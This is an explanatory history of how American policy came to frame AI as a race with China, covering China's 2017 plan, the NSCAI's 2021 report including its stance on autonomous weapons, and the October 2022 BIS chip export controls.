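# The AI race with China in American policy before 2025

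## What does it mean to call AI a race with China, and where did the idea come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising speech, translating or planning. The US Department of Defense paid for much of the early research in the 1950s and 1960s, and as late as 2016 the White House still treated AI mainly as a question of science budgets. By the end of 2024, both Republicans and Democrats described AI as a contest with China that the United States must win. Four official documents mark the change: a temporary commission's report, a set of export controls on computer chips, a presidential memorandum and a standing commission's recommendation. All four date from 2021 or later, but most parts of the idea behind them had appeared by 2020.

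### The parts of a race

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest with China in which being first or staying ahead is the main aim of policy. People who use the full framing identify a rival, a prize that only the winner gets, a measure of who is ahead, a deadline, and a remedy.

Late in 2017, Gregory Allen, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described AI as a race with China. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* identified the prize as the technological supremacy that the United States had enjoyed since the Soviet Union fell. To measure China's progress, Allen cited Chinese victories in machine-learning competitions and a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu, which he said beat human performance a year before any Western firm managed it. He set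 a deadline of 2025 and called for a surge of attention and money like the one that followed Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. He thought Chinese dominance was likely without a massive shift in American policy.

One part of Allen's argument can be wrong without the others being wrong. He relied on competition medals and one company's product, which tell us little about a whole country, and he himself wrote that China remained behind overall. He also got the deadline wrong, since the Chinese government had set its goal of world leadership for 2030. But neither problem refutes his point that the same AI techniques are useful for commerce, surveillance and war. China can be a serious military concern even if there is no date on which one side will have won.

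Three words recur in American statements on the subject, with different meanings. "Competition" is the loosest. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 National Security Strategy* refers to "great power rivalry and competition", which implies opposed interests but no end point, and competitors in trade or science can both end up richer. "Leadership" is a position, but officials have seldom specified what kind. President Trump's 2019 phrase, "continued American leadership in AI", could mean having the most capable systems, the widest use of them, or the most say over technical standards. "Race" is the strongest. The phrase "lose the race for supremacy", from the subtitle of Allen's article, implies a finish line and a single winner. A government that wants leadership can still decide that slow, careful testing is the way to keep it, but one that believes it is in a race has to see every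 month of testing as an advantage to its rival.

### The Go matches and China's plan

Accounts of how the race began usually start with the board game Go, which people in China have played for thousands of years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, at Wuzhen in eastern China. Google DeepMind held the event with the China Go Association and the Chinese government. Chinese officials watched the first game, as did Eric Schmidt, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, who later chaired the American commission on AI and national security, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game of Go* (2017). The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage.

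Several writers called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that the games had galvanised politicians in Beijing, a remark that CNAS (2017) repeated that August. In a book extract on the Asia Society website, the investor Kai-Fu Lee noted that the government released its national AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. Allen argued that Sputnik had frightened Americans because it showed that rocketry mattered and that they were behind in it, and that AlphaGo had shown China the same about AI.

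The chronology supports only part of this. Chinese officials completed the national plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after the Wuzhen event ended, which is very little time to prepare a programme running from brain science to agriculture. They could also build on a Chinese AI industry plan from May 2016, a year before Ke Jie played, which CSET has translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* notes that China had added AI to its innovation strategy for 2030 earlier in 2017. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the state set any targets. The matches did not start the policy, though they may well have made it more urgent and drawn public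 attention to it.

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of four specialists in Chinese technology policy, made it available in English within two weeks. The council set goals for three dates, each with a target for the size of the industry:

| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
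|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Be in step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; China as the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

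Many of the reasons for these goals were domestic. The State Council wanted a new source of growth for a slowing economy, and help with an ageing population, pollution, hospitals and courts. It expected companies to choose the technical direction while the state planned, guided and regulated. By 2030 it also wanted fuller laws and ethical norms for AI. For that year it singled out brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, is not among the goals.

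The council also called AI "a new focus of international competition", spoke of building a first-mover advantage, and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results. It listed national defence among the fields that should use AI, and it valued the technology for monitoring public opinion and keeping "social stability". Americans who saw strategic ambition in the plan read it correctly, but they tended to leave out the council's frank account of Chinese weakness. The council conceded that China was behind the developed countries and lacked, among other things, major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips.

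The plan has four of the framing's five parts: a prize, dates, yardsticks and a remedy. The State Council named no rival when it set out the situation and the goals, and referred only to "the world's major developed countries". The American press supplied one at once. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017), published that July, described a plan to catch up by 2020 and become the leading centre of innovation a decade later. The more substantial worry it raised was that the Trump administration was trying to cut science spending just as China prepared to raise its own. Allen gave 2025 as the date for China to lead the world, but the plan set that goal for 2030 and made a promise only about "some" technologies for 2025. A list of targets is poor evidence of whether the Chinese government went on to do what it had planned.

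### What Washington wrote, 2016 to 2020

American officials had noticed Chinese research before any of this. In October 2016 the Obama White House published two reports on AI. One of them, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, dealt with research funding and came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. NITRD staff had searched an index of scholarly journals for articles mentioning "deep learning", the methods based on many-layered neural networks that are behind most recent progress in AI. The number of these articles grew sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and the United States no longer published the most, even among articles cited at least once.

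The NITRD staff presented this as a sign that research was becoming more global, and compared countries only in their charts. The South China Morning Post's *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research* went further, describing the two countries as pulling away from the rest in a "research race" and warning that China might get to dictate the terms on which others used the technology. Newspapers were therefore already using the language of a race in 2016, but they based it on a weak measure. Searching for a phrase counts papers regardless of quality, and even a poor paper can easily get a single citation.

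The administration proposed more money for long-term basic research, on top of the roughly $1.1 billion that the government had spent on unclassified AI work in 2015. The stated purpose was for the country to "remain a world leader", a phrase that leaves room for other leaders. Officials also advised agencies to monitor progress abroad and exchange information with foreign governments. The administration did not declare an opponent or set a date.

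Fourteen months later, the White House (2017) named China as an opponent in the National Security Strategy, a statement of the president's foreign and defence policy. The December 2017 document called China and Russia "revisionist powers" that were actively competing against the United States. It also rejected what it described as a decades-old belief that helping China to rise would make China more liberal. The chapter on prosperity lists AI with encryption, gene editing, nanotechnology and other fields that the government would prioritise "to maintain our competitive advantage". Neither passage contains a measure of who led in AI or a date by which the race would be decided.

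The Obama research plan aimed to produce more knowledge, and in its 2017 strategy the Trump White House also sought to stop knowledge from leaking. It proposed stricter screening of foreign investment, firmer action against intellectual property theft, and possible restrictions on science students from certain countries. Export controls on chips have the same aim. Even so, the administration wrote that Chinese and Russian intentions were "not necessarily fixed" and that it was ready to cooperate where interests overlapped. Think-tank writers were blunter. Ten days before the strategy appeared, CNAS's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017) told Americans that they had to match China's effort or be eclipsed in "this latest round of great-power competition".

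Trump made leadership in AI a policy of its own on 11 February 2019 with an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order opens by claiming that the United States is already "the world leader" in AI research and use. It told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more government data to researchers, train workers, help develop technical standards, and protect American technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The word "China" does not appear in the order, but "strategic competitor" is the official term for a rival state, and in practice it chiefly means China. The law firm Mayer Brown told its clients in *President Trump Launches AI Strategy for Federal Government* (2019) that the order was an implicit response to Chinese efforts, which was surely right. Trump set no date for the contest and no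 test of who was winning it, and he let each agency decide how much to budget.

Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for a national commission on AI in March 2018. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) that year in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, the commission's executive director, Bajraktari, later described its assignment from Congress as maintaining the country's "advantage" in AI, which implies that the country was ahead and that another could catch up.

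By September 2020 the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, who had watched AlphaGo play in Wuzhen, was openly using the language of a race. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021) contains a transcript of his testimony. "We want America to win," he told the committee's members, and he called for whatever it would take to secure leadership, as though the two were one aim. He called China a peer, perhaps a year or two behind, a personal estimate for which he gave no data at the hearing, and added that the Chinese did not lead in most areas. He argued that the prize was unusually large because every new line of scientific inquiry would now begin with AI. On timing, he said only that he agreed with setting a goal of winning sooner. James Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the hearing, spoke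 of "a race for talent".

The idea of an AI race with China came together gradually between 2016 and 2020, from several sources. Government statisticians supplied a measure, the Chinese State Council set target dates, and the Trump White House named China as a rival. Journalists and think-tank analysts combined these into the idea of a race before any president did.

### Advice, rules and orders

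The requirements in a government document matter more than what officials write in it about China. The US government issues several kinds of documents that look alike but differ greatly in how binding they are.

Congress gives a temporary commission a question, staff and a closing date, but the commission's report is only advice, and neither Congress nor any agency or company has to follow it. A commission gets results when members of Congress turn its proposals into bills. In 2020, for example, Langevin and Stefanik sponsored 11 provisions for the House version of the next defence act, based on the NSCAI's early recommendations. Those provisions could not bind anyone until the Senate had agreed to them and the act had become law.

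Export controls legally bar companies from sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence, and violators risk fines and prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under powers Congress granted in the same 2018 defence act that created the NSCAI. Because BIS can issue new rules without another vote in Congress, export controls are by far the quickest way for the government to restrict chipmakers based on its view of China.

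A presidential memorandum binds the agencies of the executive branch. In 2019, on the day he issued an executive order on AI, Trump also signed a national security memorandum on protecting the American advantage in AI. His national security adviser then had 120 days to deliver an action plan, which could be secret, and once the president approved it, the agencies concerned had to carry it out. Such documents place no duties on private firms, although an agency may reach them through its contracts or its powers under other laws. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)*, as applying mainly to government. The order depended on money that only Congress could provide, and it gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court. A later president can cancel an order or a memorandum with a signature.

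The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is also an advisory body, but it is permanent. Congress created the 12-member commission in 2000 to report to it every year on relations with China. Its recommendations have no more legal force than those of a temporary commission, and it cannot spend money to carry them out. However, it can repeat a recommendation the following year.

In order of date, the four documents are:

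- **March 2021:** the final report of the NSCAI (advice to Congress and the president)
- **October 2022:** the chip export controls issued by BIS (binding on companies)
- **24 October 2024:** President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25 (binding on federal agencies)
- **November 2024:** the USCC's annual report and recommendations (advice to Congress)

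## What did the National Security Commission on AI tell Congress in 2021?

On 1 March 2021 the 15 members of the NSCAI released their final report. It had 751 pages and more than 100 recommendations, with draft bills in an appendix for Congress to adapt. The commissioners were technologists, academics, former security officials and business executives, some of them from companies that sell AI. Their task, according to the NSCAI's *Preface*, was to recommend how to "advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defence. Congress had not asked them whether the United States should hurry, so they were unlikely to propose slowing down.

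### The commissioners' argument

Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* gave the conclusion first: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

The NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* argues that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. It adds that advances in AI build on themselves and bring "significant first-mover advantages". The argument depends heavily on this claim, because being first is worth far less if the country in second place can copy the leader within a year, but the summary gives no evidence for it. Schmidt and Work themselves described AI as often open-source and spreading rapidly, which suggests that the first-mover advantage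 may be smaller.

The commissioners wrote that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They accepted that a foreign country's success in technology is not a threat in itself. In the strategy chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they reviewed China's research papers, investors and companies, and wrote that none of these would be a security concern if China did not have an authoritarian government that threatened American interests.

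This is why Schmidt and Work called the contest "also a values competition". They pointed to the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression, at home and increasingly abroad. Without the argument about values, the commissioners would have had little more than a case for industrial policy. But they acknowledged that technology can feed extremism inside a democracy too, so an American lead would not by itself make AI safe for democratic government.

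Finally, the commission argued that companies could not keep the lead on their own. Federal spending on research had fallen from a peak of more than 2% of national output to 0.7% in 2018, and Schmidt and Work feared that only a few big firms and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs. The commission concluded that the government had to reorganise itself and spend more, but denied wanting a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

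In this report, an official American body combined all five parts of the race framing: China as the rival, technological predominance as the prize, rankings of national progress as the measure, 2025 and the coming decade as deadlines, and a long list of remedies. The commissioners also wrote that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon". They were right, since no single event in AI would obviously end the race as a moon landing could. But they still wanted the country to win, and they didn't define winning in either the letter or the summary.

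### China as a peer

Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The public evidence supports the claim that China led in some applications better than the claim that it was a peer in many areas. In its strategy chapter, the NSCAI conceded that the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, though the gap was closing quickly, and gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. The commissioners cited Chinese advances in language processing and facial recognition, respected research papers, heavy investment and a series of government plans, which are good evidence that China was a strong second.

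Schmidt's public assessment had changed little since the commission's interim report in 2019. FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'* reported him saying then that the best and most original papers still came from the West and that China was ahead in two areas, one of them surveillance by facial recognition. When the final report came out, Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) listed payment technology and facial recognition as Chinese strengths. Schmidt allowed that the United States might not need to lead in mass surveillance, which was one of China's clearest leads and a use of AI that the commissioners condemned.

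Four commissioners defended the report before two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked Schmidt whether China was leading in AI. "We are a little bit ahead but not very much," Schmidt replied. He thought Americans were better at algorithms and the Chinese better at electronic commerce, financial transactions and surveillance. Gilman Louie, a commissioner and the first head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund, said the Chinese knew they could not compete with America's top 1% in AI and meant to apply what Americans discovered. He considered China a peer in using AI but clearly behind in inventing it.

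Work told members about a classified annex on what rivals were doing with AI, and said that some of the intelligence had surprised even him. That intelligence may well have justified more alarm about China's armed forces than the published pages do, but outsiders could not check.

People also stated the claim more strongly as they repeated it. The commissioners had written of "a reasonable chance" that China would achieve superiority within a decade. Stefanik told the hearing they had concluded that China *will* achieve it within the decade unless the United States fixed its problems by 2025. Schmidt told Rogers that, according to the report, the United States could lose its lead within "a few years". Work said that the winner of the AI competition would gain an economic advantage of $13 trillion to $15 trillion, citing the consultancies McKinsey and BCG. But McKinsey's $13 trillion, from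 2018, was an estimate of extra output for the whole world by 2030, not of one country's advantage.

Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state, came closest to doubting China's targets. He said the Chinese government would probably declare itself the leader in 2030 whether or not it had succeeded. But he concluded that the United States should declare that it would lead by 2029.

### Money, chips and people

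The commissioners put numbers or dates on most of their main proposals:

| Proposal | Size or date |
|---|---|
| "AI-ready" Defense Department and intelligence agencies | By 2025 |
| Civilian AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025 |
| Support for chip factories in the United States | About $35 billion |
| Lead over China in advanced chips | At least two generations |
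| New scholarships in science and technology | 25,000 undergraduate, 5,000 graduate, 500 doctoral |
| Digital service academy | About $40 million to begin; first graduates after up to seven years |

In their letter, Schmidt and Work put the figure for AI research at $40 billion but didn't say over what period. Schmidt told the House that it was an annual sum covering both defence and civilian work, which matches the two research lines in the table. The commissioners proposed to reach the civilian target by doubling the budget every year. Five doublings multiply a budget by 32, so they were starting from about $1 billion, roughly the 2015 level. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They compared the investment with the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96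 billion in 2021 dollars.

The commissioners' argument about chips was based on where they were made. AI runs on advanced semiconductors, and one plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones. American firms no longer made any. The commissioners wanted the country to have several sources of leading-edge production on its own soil and to stay at least two generations ahead of China. A generation is one step in manufacturing, usually taking a few years, that lets a chipmaker fit more circuitry into the same space.

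The goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chipmaking was oddly worded, since the United States had itself fallen behind. Axios pointed out that Intel was the only American company still focused on leading-edge manufacturing, and that it was struggling to keep up with South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. New factories could restore American production, but the size of the gap with China would also depend on how fast Chinese firms advanced. The commissioners therefore proposed coordinating with allies on export controls for the equipment used to make advanced chips. In a written answer after the hearing, Work recommended concentrating on "chokepoints" that the United States and its allies controlled, such as the photolithography machines that use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. In 2022 the Biden administration dropped the two-generation goal and sought the largest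 lead possible.

Work explained that being "AI-ready" by 2025 meant having the foundations in place for using AI across the armed forces: shared cloud computing and data, staff who understood software, and ways of buying software that differed from those used for ships. The commissioners thought that the shortage of skilled people was the biggest obstacle. Schmidt told members about a brilliant young analyst of cyber attacks who was due to move to a non-technical job a week later because the rotation required it.

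Their most eye-catching proposal was a digital service academy, an accredited university where students would pay no tuition and then owe the government five years of civilian work. Stefanik pointed out that an academy that needed up to seven years to produce its first graduates could not help meet a 2025 deadline. Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner and former telecommunications regulator, responded with quicker measures, including a reserve corps of civilian technologists who would each serve at least 38 days a year. Work added that the Pentagon already employed many good programmers but had no system for finding them.

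The commissioners wanted the United States to admit more skilled foreigners and let them stay. Louie told the House that anyone who earned an American doctorate in science or technology should receive a visa, subject to screening. Schmidt said that many of the top researchers in American universities were graduate students from China. But the commissioners also recommended stricter visa vetting to prevent harmful research collaborations, and the two policies would often apply to the same people. They listed this conflict in the strategy chapter among the hard choices the government still had to make.

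Separate White House bodies already dealt with security, economics and science, and only the president or vice president could reconcile them when they disagreed. The commission proposed a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, under the vice president, to settle such conflicts. The NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) includes a draft executive order, ready for signature, that would have given the council a year to write a national technology strategy.

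### Partners, safeguards and talks

In the report, Schmidt and Work treated cooperation and rivalry as suited to different problems. They wrote that "we should race together with partners" where the aim was a breakthrough for all humanity, such as discovering vaccines. But in the next sentence, they wrote that the country had to win the competition with China.

The commissioners devoted a chapter to what they called "justified confidence" in AI systems. They argued that if systems fail or behave unpredictably, commanders will not use them, Congress will not pay for them and the public will not support them. They wanted more research on making AI secure and robust, better testing at the Pentagon, and a senior official responsible for AI in each of the main agencies. Their argument treats safety as a way to get AI into use faster, which gives an agency good reason to prevent failures that users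 can see but much less reason to worry about harms to other people.

The next chapter, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, covered some of those harms. The commissioners recommended tools for auditing government AI, more openness about where agencies use it, and due process and redress for people affected by its decisions. Both chapters were already in the NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) that January, so they were not last-minute additions to soften the tone.

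The commissioners also opposed a complete break with China. As Klein reported in the South China Morning Post, they believed the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". They used the term "targeted disentanglement" for separation in a few sectors that matter for security. They wrote that ties between American and Chinese researchers and firms were often good for both sides.

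The commissioners proposed two sets of talks with Beijing. The State Department would lead one on science and technology, as the technology news site VentureBeat reported. Officials would look for joint projects on climate change, public health and natural disasters, and raise complaints about issues such as data and intellectual property. The second would be a security dialogue on how AI might cause a crisis to escalate, which the commissioners wanted to keep separate so that political disputes could not shut it down. American officials already had such a forum with Russia. China had resisted one for nearly a decade, but Chinese experts had joined several unofficial meetings on military AI over the previous year, which the commissioners took as a sign of interest.

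### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A reviewer for the military news site Defense One (2021) praised the report and expected the commissioners' judgments on these weapons to be its most controversial part.

The NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* says that well-designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorises their use, and that the Pentagon's procedures are good enough to ensure this. It also says there is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures, and that the United States should not support a global ban on such weapons.

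The commission argued that mistaken identity is the leading cause of accidental attacks in combat, and that better target recognition could save civilians. A human commander would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. But once a person had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, an autonomous weapon could carry it out without human approval for each step, with more frequent checks in a crowded city than in the open sea. The commissioners thought that requiring approval at every step might push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons.

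The commission gave three main reasons against a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would have to read the code inside other countries' weapons. Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, so a treaty would restrain only the countries that did. The point about verification is the most persuasive, because two weapons can look identical and differ only in their software.

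The judgment about competitors has less support. The commissioners noted that Russia and China had published nothing like the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and wrote that the two countries' procedures were secret, "if they exist at all". The lack of publications is weak evidence, because secretive governments may have procedures they don't publish. The two countries' actions were better evidence. Russian forces had used poorly performing robotic vehicles in Syria, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous strikes.

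Opponents had campaigned for a treaty for about eight years, with the support of 30 countries, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. They held that only human control makes it possible to judge whether an attack is proportionate and to assign blame for a war crime. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commissioners' confidence with the view of human rights and arms control groups that nobody can trust fully autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed to a tension between the commissioners' rejection of a new treaty and their worry that adversaries would interpret existing law differently. If governments can interpret the current rules in conflicting ways, that is a reason to write clearer ones.

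Although the commissioners defended these weapons, they warned that armies might rush untested systems into service, and that machines reacting to one another could start or widen a war by accident. So they asked the government to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. They also called for research into ways of verifying future arms control agreements, and were open to regulating particular types of weapon once governments could check compliance.

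Nobody could verify the nuclear pledge either, but the commissioners thought it would help. They called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. But they described a different situation, in which each country would have less reason to automate its nuclear forces if it believed that others were not doing so. An unverified promise can be useful there because neither side gains by breaking it. The same may not hold for drones, because an army could win battles by cheating. This difference could justify treating the two cases differently, but the commissioners did not state it.

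At the House hearing, only Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked how humans would stay in control. Work answered that under Pentagon policy a human would always be behind decisions over life, and that no machine should ever have the authority to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Louie added that commanders must remain accountable for the weapons they deploy. Work's assurance went further than the Pentagon's directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The commissioners' own chapter allows a machine to finish an attack that a person has authorised, so a human would not necessarily decide each killing.

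Critics objected to the tone as well. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* said the report reinforced a belief, common among senior Democrats and Republicans, that the United States was in a long struggle with China for global supremacy. Nobody raised that objection at the hearing, where the commissioners were the only witnesses. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, spoke of a "new global arms race", and Louie of the "next arms race". When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how to explain the threat to his constituents, Schmidt and Work again talked about values, citing free speech, privacy, and the Chinese government's treatment of minorities.

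The critics could have cited the commission's own 2025 deadline. If competition tempts armies to field weapons before they are ready, a deadline adds to the temptation. Stefanik said at the hearing that the Pentagon "must be willing to take on risk". The commissioners relied on testing to contain that risk, which would work only if the Pentagon was willing to miss the deadline when a system failed its tests.

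### From recommendations to law

Rogers promised the commissioners that their work would not "just sit on a shelf". Congress had already adopted some of it. Langevin, again in the chair, counted 13 provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2021 that came from the commission's early recommendations, most of them about the AI workforce. That act became law two months before the final report appeared, so the count does not cover the 100 or more proposals that followed.

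The government carried out only some of the commission's largest final proposals. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, slightly more than the commission had asked for. By the end of 2024, the government had not created the proposed Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House or opened the proposed digital service academy.

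## What did the October 2022 chip export controls do, and on what reasoning?

The NSCAI had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that such a lead was no longer enough. He was speaking at a Washington conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the private organisation that continued the NSCAI's work. Three weeks later BIS issued the broadest US restrictions yet on chip sales to China. But BIS and Sullivan gave different reasons for the policy, so it could achieve his goal without achieving the bureau's.

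### From a steady lead to the largest possible one

Sullivan told the conference that export policy had followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said that for technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as ...", according to the text the White House released.

Under a sliding scale, officials raise the limit on what a rival may buy each time American technology improves, so the rival keeps advancing but stays about the same distance behind. If officials instead want the largest possible lead, they have no reason to raise the limit, and the gap grows as American chips improve.

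The change also affected what the controls were for. Officials had usually judged a sale by how the buyer would use the item. They would block the sale of a computer or machine tool for a missile programme, but often let a carmaker buy the same item. Sullivan focused instead on the technology itself, calling computing, along with biotechnology and clean energy, a "force multiplier" and saying that leadership in each was a national security imperative. On that view, any advanced chip sold to China shortens the American lead, even if it is used in a hospital or a search engine, so it makes sense to withhold the whole capability.

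Sullivan used Russia as his example when he talked about export controls, and did not name China. The United States and its allies had imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia earlier that year. He said that Russia had resorted to putting dishwasher chips into military equipment, and that such controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. Russia was a poor guide to China, which had a large chip industry of its own and was a major customer of the American firms concerned. Russia also kept obtaining Western chips through third countries.

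William Reinsch, who had run export controls under President Clinton, thought Sullivan's speech was the most explicit statement so far of a shift in policy. In *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he contrasted it with the older practice of controlling fewer items more strictly. He objected that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export revenue. With less revenue, they would have less to spend on research, so controls intended to lengthen the American lead could shorten it. Reinsch also doubted that allies would join in against China as they had against Russia.

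### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave narrower reasons in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens without regard for their rights. BIS mentioned China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but did not give preserving an American lead as a reason for the rule.

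To justify restricting the whole country because of these military and police uses, BIS relied on "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry. If an exporter cannot tell which buyers will pass chips to the army, the only safe course is to restrict sales to all of them. This argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any useful technology. In practice, BIS limited the controls by setting high technical thresholds.

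In one passage, BIS came very close to Sullivan's position by objecting to a Chinese capability regardless of how it was used. It wrote that China's ability to make these advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to American national security.

The nuclear example also only partly fits the rule. BIS pointed to two Chinese supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. A Chinese military university had built them with American processors, and the US government believed they were being used for nuclear weapons work. BIS had already restricted sales to that university in 2015. When TianHe-2 first ran in 2013, its peak speed was about 55 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), but the new supercomputer rule starts at 100. If China could do nuclear weapons work on a machine of that size, a ban on faster ones might slow improvements but could not remove that ability.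 The chip threshold suits Sullivan's purpose better because BIS set it just below the A100, the Nvidia processor most developers then used to train large AI models.

BIS had a legal reason to use the narrower language. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the executive branch to restrict exports only as far as national security and foreign policy required, so a wish to stay ahead in a commercial technology would have been a weak basis for a rule. Staying ahead and limiting Chinese weapons and surveillance are compatible aims, because a country with far more computing power would probably gain a military advantage. But one would judge the first by the size of the gap in chips, and the second by what happens to Chinese weapons and surveillance.

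Most of the NSCAI's proposals for the AI race aimed to speed up American progress. With the October rule, the administration also set out to slow China's.

### How the rule worked

BIS brought the rule into force in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. It skipped the usual public comment period, citing urgency, and invited comments afterwards. It expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. Most would face a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

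The best-known part of the controls requires companies to get a licence before sending China any chip that exceeds limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The same rule covers computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip.

BIS also restricted supercomputers, because a builder can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. Reaching that level would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 A100s, depending on which of the chip's circuits one counts. A seller who knows that parts are going into such a machine in China needs a licence even for many chips below the main thresholds. This rule is weak because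 it depends on what the seller knows, and a Chinese cloud company can order chips in batches without saying how it will arrange them.

BIS also drew up a new list of chipmaking equipment, mostly tools that deposit very thin layers of metal. One entry covers machines that can use tungsten or cobalt to fill, without gaps, holes less than 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide and more than five times as deep as they are wide. Chipmakers need tools like this to wire up tiny transistors.

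A list of machines has an obvious gap, because a factory also needs thousands of ordinary parts. BIS therefore restricted every item under its jurisdiction, down to spare parts, if the seller knows that it will help to make advanced chips at a Chinese plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out which plants count:

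| Product | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which do the calculations | Three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better |
| DRAM, the working memory of a computer | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less (half the distance between repeated lines) |
| NAND, which keeps data when the power is off | 128 layers or more |

License applications for Chinese-owned plants face a presumption of denial. BIS promised to consider applications for foreign-owned plants in China case by case, which mattered most to the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

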